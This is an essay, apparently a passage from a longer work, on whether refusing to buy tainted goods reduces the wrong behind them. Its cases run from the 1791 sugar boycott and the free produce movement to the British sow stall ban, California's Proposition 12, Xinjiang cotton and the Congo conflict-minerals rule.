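In April 1791 the House of Commons voted by 163 to 88 against abolishing the British slave trade. Three months later William Fox, a Baptist bookseller in London, published an anonymous pamphlet urging people to give up West Indian sugar and rum. He wrote, "If we purchase the commodity we participate in the crime" (reprinted in *The Political Writings of William Fox*).

Fox calculated that a family using 5 pounds of sugar a week, with rum in proportion, would prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months, which comes to about 450 pounds of sugar. He thought the slave trade to the British islands would end if 38,000 such families abstained. He told readers who thought their own share too small to matter that if a hundred assassins stab one victim, each is guilty of the whole murder.

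Fox's arithmetic works only if planters grow a pound less for every pound that British families refuse, and they might sell the sugar abroad instead. Fox replied that unsold sugar would flood foreign markets and push down the price, and that no planter would buy more slaves to supply a falling market. He pointed out that exporting sugar equal to only a tenth of British imports had recently raised the British price by 50%. High prices also hurt the people already enslaved, because planters took away the plots where they grew their food, planted cane there and worked them harder.

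He was probably right about the direction of the effect. But a lower price also attracts new buyers, as it does with chickens, so production would have fallen by less than the amount British families gave up.

Many people took his advice. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, who travelled the country collecting support, estimated that 300,000 had stopped using West Indian sugar. *Moral Commerce*, a history of the boycott, puts the number at perhaps half a million. Some grocers reported that their sugar sales had fallen by a third to a half within a few months, while sales of sugar from India rose more than tenfold.

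At five people to a family, Clarkson's 300,000 would make 60,000 families, well over the 38,000 that Fox thought would end the trade. Yet British ships kept carrying enslaved Africans until Parliament banned the trade in 1807. This is not quite a fair test of Fox's arithmetic, because many of these families must have used less than 5 pounds of sugar a week, and the boycott faded after 1792. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue also rose in revolt, which cut the supply of sugar and raised its price. Parisians were rioting over sugar by January 1792, so planters who lost customers in Britain could find others.

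We therefore can't say how many people the boycott saved from slavery, or even whether it reduced the planters' income. Its cost to buyers is a little clearer. A family that drank its tea unsweetened saved money, which is partly why Queen Charlotte recommends it to her daughters in a James Gillray cartoon. Families that switched to Indian sugar paid more, because import duties protected the West Indian planters. O'Donnell (2009), in *There's Death in the Pot!*, quotes an 1825 pamphlet claiming that sugar would be at least a penny a pound cheaper without these duties.

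The boycott may have done more through politics. Clarkson thought people who gave up sugar would be more willing to sign petitions, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with at least 390,000 names. The Commons then voted to end the trade gradually, though the House of Lords never passed the bill. But anger about slavery led people both to sign petitions and to give up sugar, so we can't tell from the petitions how much the boycott added.

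### Shops that sold only free-labour goods

In the nineteenth century, abolitionists in the free produce movement ran shops in Britain and the United States that sold only goods made by free workers, to give shoppers an alternative to goods made by slaves. The Chipstone Foundation describes a sugar bowl that carried a simpler version of Fox's sum, the promise that if six families used East India sugar, "one Slave less is required".

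By the 1840s the movement's main concern was cotton, but very little free-labour cotton was available. O'Donnell reports that in the early 1850s Britain imported only a few hundred bales of it, while taking between one and two million bales a year from the American slave states. A Quaker association in Philadelphia had 10,000 yards of free-labour cloth made in its first year and 60,000 in 1847, according to *Moral Commerce*. But George Taylor, who ran a free-labour shop in the city for twenty years, often received his stock late and out of season, and it was more expensive and of lower quality than slave-made goods. The abolitionist Lucretia Mott called free-labour sweets "an abomination". Dishonest traders also sold ordinary goods as free-labour ones, until customers no longer trusted the labels.

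William Lloyd Garrison, the best-known American abolitionist, supported free produce at first and called for more free produce societies. By the mid-1830s he was withdrawing his support because he had come to believe that slaveholders wanted absolute power more than money, so a boycott would not move them. He also thought that searching for cotton grown without slave labor gave people an excuse to do nothing more for slaves. Later he added that abolitionists had a better right than anyone to wear what slaves had made.

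Garrison's view of the slaveholders is hard to reconcile with the market for slaves. Henry Highland Garnet, who had escaped from slavery and toured Britain for the movement, told his audiences that when slaves sold well in America, the price of cotton was sure to be high in Liverpool. If Garnet was right, planters were responding to profit, and a large enough boycott would have affected them. Garrison's complaint about wasted effort is harder to answer, because finding a few hundred bales took years of work by people who could have been campaigning.

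O'Donnell writes that most historians agree ethical shopping had little effect on abolition, and she finds little evidence that slaveholders paid attention to it. But the movement replaced so little of the cotton that it could hardly have hurt them, so its failure doesn't show what a large boycott would have done. The movement did keep some people interested in abolition when enthusiasm was low, and it gave women, who could not vote, a way to act. Sarah Pugh, a Philadelphia Quaker, never expected to know whether she had helped any particular slave. She said she had to live with her own conscience, which is a reason to refuse tainted goods even if refusing changes nothing.

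### Opening the market to slave-grown sugar

Parliament abolished slavery in the West Indies in the 1830s, which turned the planters there into constrained agents against their will. Jamaica's sugar exports fell by almost half. For a while, import duties protected the planters from competitors who still used slaves. O'Donnell reports that in the early 1840s the duty was 24 shillings per hundredweight on West Indian sugar and 63 shillings on sugar from Latin America. The Sugar Act of 1846 began to remove this protection, making slave-grown sugar easier to buy in Britain.

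British buyers gained. John Bright, a Quaker politician who had campaigned for free trade, said in 1877 that sugar imports had grown enormously and the price had fallen a great deal. But speakers at the Quakers' yearly meeting in 1847 complained that opening British ports to sugar from Brazil and Cuba had already raised the price of slaves and land there and enlarged the African slave trade. They were campaigners speaking only a year after the change, and other things also affect the price of slaves. Still, planters who expect to sell more sugar will usually bid more for land and for people to work it.

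The evidence from this episode that buying expands a forbidden practice is stronger than the evidence from the boycotts that refusing to buy shrinks it. Here a whole country changed its terms of trade at once, and no revolt in a rival colony pushed prices the other way. Abolitionists had expected free workers to outproduce slaves, which would have left the West Indies with no need for protective duties. But some of them ended up defending the duties alongside the planters they had fought for decades.

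### Banning sow stalls but not the pork

Britain put its pig farmers in a similar position on 1 January 1999, when it banned sow stalls, narrow cages in which a pregnant pig usually cannot turn around. The rest of the European Union did not restrict the stalls until fourteen years later, and British shops could still sell pork from foreign farms that used them.

The government said it had no choice. In February 1999, a junior minister told Parliament that no member state could ban pork that met the EU's own rules (Hansard, 1999). In October, the agriculture minister told MPs that banning meat because of how farmers had treated the animals would also break world trade rules (Hansard, 1999).

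According to BPEX (2011), the body that promoted British pork, the British pig herd then shrank by 40% in about a decade, and imports of pig meat rose by almost half between 2000 and 2007. BPEX's figures imply that imports made up more than 60% of the pig meat consumed in Britain by around 2010, and FarmingUK's *EU farmers flouting welfare rules causing UK counterparts to lose out* gives a similar share.

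The share of imported pork that came from farms with stalls is less certain. Soon after the ban, a minister thought that the share of imports falling short of the new British standard was "likely to be very small", according to Hansard's *Pork Imports*. BPEX claimed that most of the imported pork would have been illegal to produce in Britain. BPEX wanted shops to buy British, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but the estimates it collected from banks and foreign industry groups make the minister's guess look far too low.

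| Supplier to Britain | Estimated readiness in 2011 for the EU's 2013 stall rules |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Nearly a third of producers expected to fall short |
| Netherlands | A third of producers already complied |
| Germany | 20% of sows |
| Belgium | 20% of sows |
| France | 30–40% of the industry |
| Ireland | Between 20% and 70% of the herd |

The EU rules allowed stalls for the first four weeks after mating, so even fewer of these farms would have met the British standard. Six EU countries had still not complied after the rules took effect in 2013. Later trade deals could widen the gap again. Faunalytics' *Why The U.K. Should Apply Its Animal Protection Standards To Imports* reports that 84 of the 88 countries with or negotiating tariff-free access to the British market for animal products have lower welfare standards.

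The ban may still have reduced the number of sows in stalls. Suppose Britain had 100 sows, the ban caused 40 of them to be replaced by sows abroad, and 70% of those foreign sows lived in stalls. That would leave 28 sows in stalls. The ban would have helped sows overall if more than 28 of the original 100 had been in stalls, and made things worse if fewer had. So imports can undo much of what a ban achieves, but they leave more sows in stalls than before only if many farmers at home had already stopped using them.

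Even that example attributes the whole decline of the herd to the ban, although Faunalytics' *The English Pig Industry, First Report Of Session 2008-09* lists other causes, including a worldwide slump in pork prices in 1998, swine fever, foot and mouth disease, and rising feed and fuel costs. A parliamentary committee that examined the industry called the early ban a significant factor in driving farms out of business and said it had left farmers at a "serious disadvantage", according to Pig Progress' *UK to insist on EU pig welfare equality* (2009). The committee also heard considerable evidence that shops paid farmers too little to cover their costs and necessary investment, as UK Parliament's *English pig industry report* (2009) notes.

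Ferguson, Wallenbeck and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of animal welfare regulations on pork trade*, studied pork trade among 13 European countries from 1991 to 2020. They recorded when each country's rules were much stricter than the EU minimum on six matters, such as sow housing and space. Pork exports were lower when rules were stricter. Imports did not clearly rise, and some results suggested that they fell, perhaps because many shoppers prefer pork from their own country. A strict country therefore seems to lose foreign customers more reliably than domestic ones.

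Britain's supermarkets promised in 1999 to support the farmers' higher standards but went on to sell about three quarters of the imported pig meat. Shops and shoppers gained from the cheaper pork, and the farmers who obeyed the rule bore its cost. Similarly, the paid spinners at the first mill would lose their jobs once the owner began buying yarn.

Buyers could have asked for better treatment of animals, since some suppliers will evidently provide it if the buyer pays. In September 2011 the meat company Danish Crown increased the bonus it paid farmers for "England" pigs, which they raised to the higher standard British customers wanted.

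### California's ban on selling the pork

Proposition 12, which California voters passed in 2018, makes the buyers pay. It bans the sale in the state of fresh pork from the offspring of any sow kept in less than 24 square feet or without room to turn around, wherever the farm is. Californians raise very few pigs but eat about 13% of the country's pork, so nearly all the affected farms are in other states.

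Pork producers argued that one state could not regulate farms in another. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected their challenge to California's pork law. The law treated farmers inside and outside California alike, and the Constitution did not forbid it merely because most of the cost fell outside the state. California could therefore apply its rules to pork from Iowa, which Britain could not do with pork from Denmark. The Court declined to hear another challenge from pork producers in June 2025. The following month the federal government sued over California's rules for eggs. Congress could override the pork rule by statute, as the industry has asked.

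The producers had estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by about 9%, but retail prices in California rose considerably more. Hawkins, Arita and Dwivedi (2024), in *Proposition 12 Pork Retail Price Impacts on California Consumers*, compared prices there with those in the rest of the country and found that the pork covered by the law had become about 20% more expensive on average, and loin about 41%. They studied the first months of enforcement, when farmers had converted few barns, so the gap could narrow as farmers convert more.

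Farmers who convert can charge more for pork sold in California, and those who don't can sell to other states. In their own case, the producers said that 28% of the industry already kept pregnant sows in groups, though many of those farms gave them too little space for California. To the extent that California's pork comes from farms that already gave sows enough space, the ban changes who buys that pork but doesn't improve the sows' lives. The law helps sows only on farms that convert because of it, and we can't tell from retail prices how many farms do.

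An earlier Californian rule on hens gives a little more evidence. It banned small cages in the state, and a companion law required eggs from elsewhere to meet the same standard. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mullally and Lusk, which found that eggs from other states made up for the fall in California's production. They also cite a 2021 study by Carter and colleagues, which found that a small number of firms came to supply more of those eggs. As in the pork trade, farms elsewhere took the business, but they had to give their hens more room to sell eggs in California.

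### Forced labour and diverted trade

The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and moved others into state labour programmes. Since June 2022, under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, American customs officers have treated anything made wholly or partly in the region as the product of forced labour unless the importer produces clear and convincing evidence that it is not. By contrast, when someone is charged with buying stolen goods, the prosecution usually has to prove that the buyer knew they were stolen.

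When a country refuses tainted goods, sellers can send them elsewhere. Suppose the world uses 100 bales of cotton, forced workers pick 20 of them, and the country that refuses those 20 needs 30 bales. If all other buyers are indifferent, traders can supply that country from the 80 clean bales, sell the tainted ones to other countries and leave production unchanged. Refusal affects production only if other buyers won't take all the tainted cotton without a discount, or if the refusing countries together need more than 80 bales. These numbers are close to the real ones, since Xinjiang grows about a fifth of the world's cotton.

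The solar industry has done much the same. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy 2023) describes manufacturers that set up separate supply chains without Xinjiang materials for the American market while still using those materials in panels sold elsewhere. American buyers pay much more for solar panels than Europeans do, although tariffs account for a good part of the difference.

Tainted goods can also reach the refusing country through other countries. In *Laundering Cotton* (2021), Murphy and colleagues traced Xinjiang cotton through Chinese mills to garment factories in countries including Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Vietnam, which sewed clothes for more than a hundred international brands. By then the United States had banned Xinjiang cotton under an older law. A shirt from one of those factories arrives as an Indonesian or Vietnamese product, and its label doesn't show where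 the cotton was picked.

Chemical tests can sometimes reveal where cotton was grown, because it carries traces of the local soil and water. In 2024 the testing companies Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir reported finding Xinjiang cotton in 19% of the products they sampled from American and other retailers, including some labelled as containing only American cotton. The companies sell such tests and may not have chosen a representative sample. But customs officers now expect goods to be rerouted through other countries, and many of the shipments they have stopped under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand.

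None of this shows whether fewer Uyghurs are doing forced labour. Suppliers in Xinjiang have lost direct access to a rich market, which must have cost some of them money, but the Chinese government runs the labour programmes for political reasons as well as profit. Garrison's doubt that a boycott would move slaveholders therefore fits Xinjiang better than it fit American slavery.

The European Union has passed a law that could make diversion harder. Its forced labour regulation will ban products made with forced labour anywhere in the world from being sold in the EU or exported from it. As adopted in 2024, it applies from 14 December 2027. Unlike the American Act, it contains no presumption that goods from a particular region were made with forced labour, so officials must establish this in each case. That will probably let more tainted goods through. But in the cotton example, if a second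 large buyer refused the tainted bales, traders would have fewer places to send them.

### A rule that may have harmed the people it was for

In 2010 the US Congress tried to cut off money to armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Section 1502 of the Dodd–Frank Act required companies to investigate and report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbours and had financed such groups. The law did not ban any purchases, but tracing the minerals was expensive and buying them elsewhere was easy, so many companies stopped buying from the region. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which wrote the detailed rule, expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially to comply.

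Most miners in eastern Congo dig by hand and have few other ways to earn money. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, compared villages near mines for the targeted minerals with other villages, before and after the law. They estimated that the law raised infant deaths near the mines by at least 143%. Mothers there seem to have used less health care, probably because their families had lost income.

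The law also changed what armed groups did. A group that controls a mine and taxes the miners has some reason to keep them alive and working. *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) found that armed groups looted and attacked civilians more often after the mines lost their value. Gold is easy to smuggle, so groups also fought over gold mines. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) estimated that in areas with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%.

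Defenders of the law reply that its early effects did not last. Congo's president suspended mining in the eastern provinces for six months from September 2010, just after Congress passed the law, so his ban caused some of the lost income. Industry and governments later set up schemes to tag minerals from approved mines, which let some buyers return. The Enough Project, an American group that had campaigned for the law, pointed to surveys in which most tin, tantalum and tungsten miners worked at sites without armed groups. If the surveys are right, the law did reduce those groups' revenue, at least from these three minerals.

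But the armed groups could find other revenue. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that it had found no evidence that the rule reduced violence in eastern Congo, and that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. Tagging has not stopped smuggling either. The rebel group M23 seized the important mines at Rubaya, which produce coltan, the ore that yields tantalum. United Nations investigators reported in 2024 that M23 was sending about 120 tonnes of coltan a month to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with Rwandan ore.

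This case differs from the locked mill because the sellers didn't commit the wrong. The companies refused to buy from miners in order to hurt the gunmen who taxed the miners, but the miners depended on the sales much more than the gunmen did. The spinners locked in the mill don't depend on it by choice, though they too could suffer if it went bankrupt and nobody let them out or fed them. A buyer can reduce that danger by giving notice before leaving, or by offering to stay if the supplier stops the wrong, as the Danish farmers' customers did.

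### Why the effects are hard to measure

Researchers cannot observe 1791 without the revolt in Saint-Domingue, so they compare places affected by a boycott or law with places that were not. This comparison can mislead when the harm can move from one place to the other. Suppose two Congolese districts each suffer 10 attacks a year, and a rule that covers only the first drives gunmen from there into the second. If three attacks move with them, the first district now has 7 and the second has 13. A researcher who compares the two would conclude that the rule prevented 6 attacks, although the total is still 20. If a rule instead moves violence into the districts it covers, the same comparison can make it look as if the rule increased violence overall.

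Trade figures can also be misleading, because they record the last country that shipped a product. When Xinjiang cotton goes through Vietnam, American imports of tainted cotton appear to fall and Vietnamese exports appear to rise, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that refusing the cotton had worked. Sudden jumps in Vietnam's purchases of Chinese fabric can help reveal the rerouting, but Vietnam might be buying more for many reasons, including American tariffs on China.

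Countries tend to ban a practice when their citizens already dislike it and many of their farmers have given it up, so some of the improvement would have come without the law. Researchers can also count only what somebody records. Customs offices keep good records of pork and cotton, and supermarkets keep good records of prices, so the effects on buyers are the easiest to estimate. To learn whether refusing tainted goods reduces forced labour, someone would have to count the people still doing it, and in Xinjiang the government does not let outsiders do that freely.
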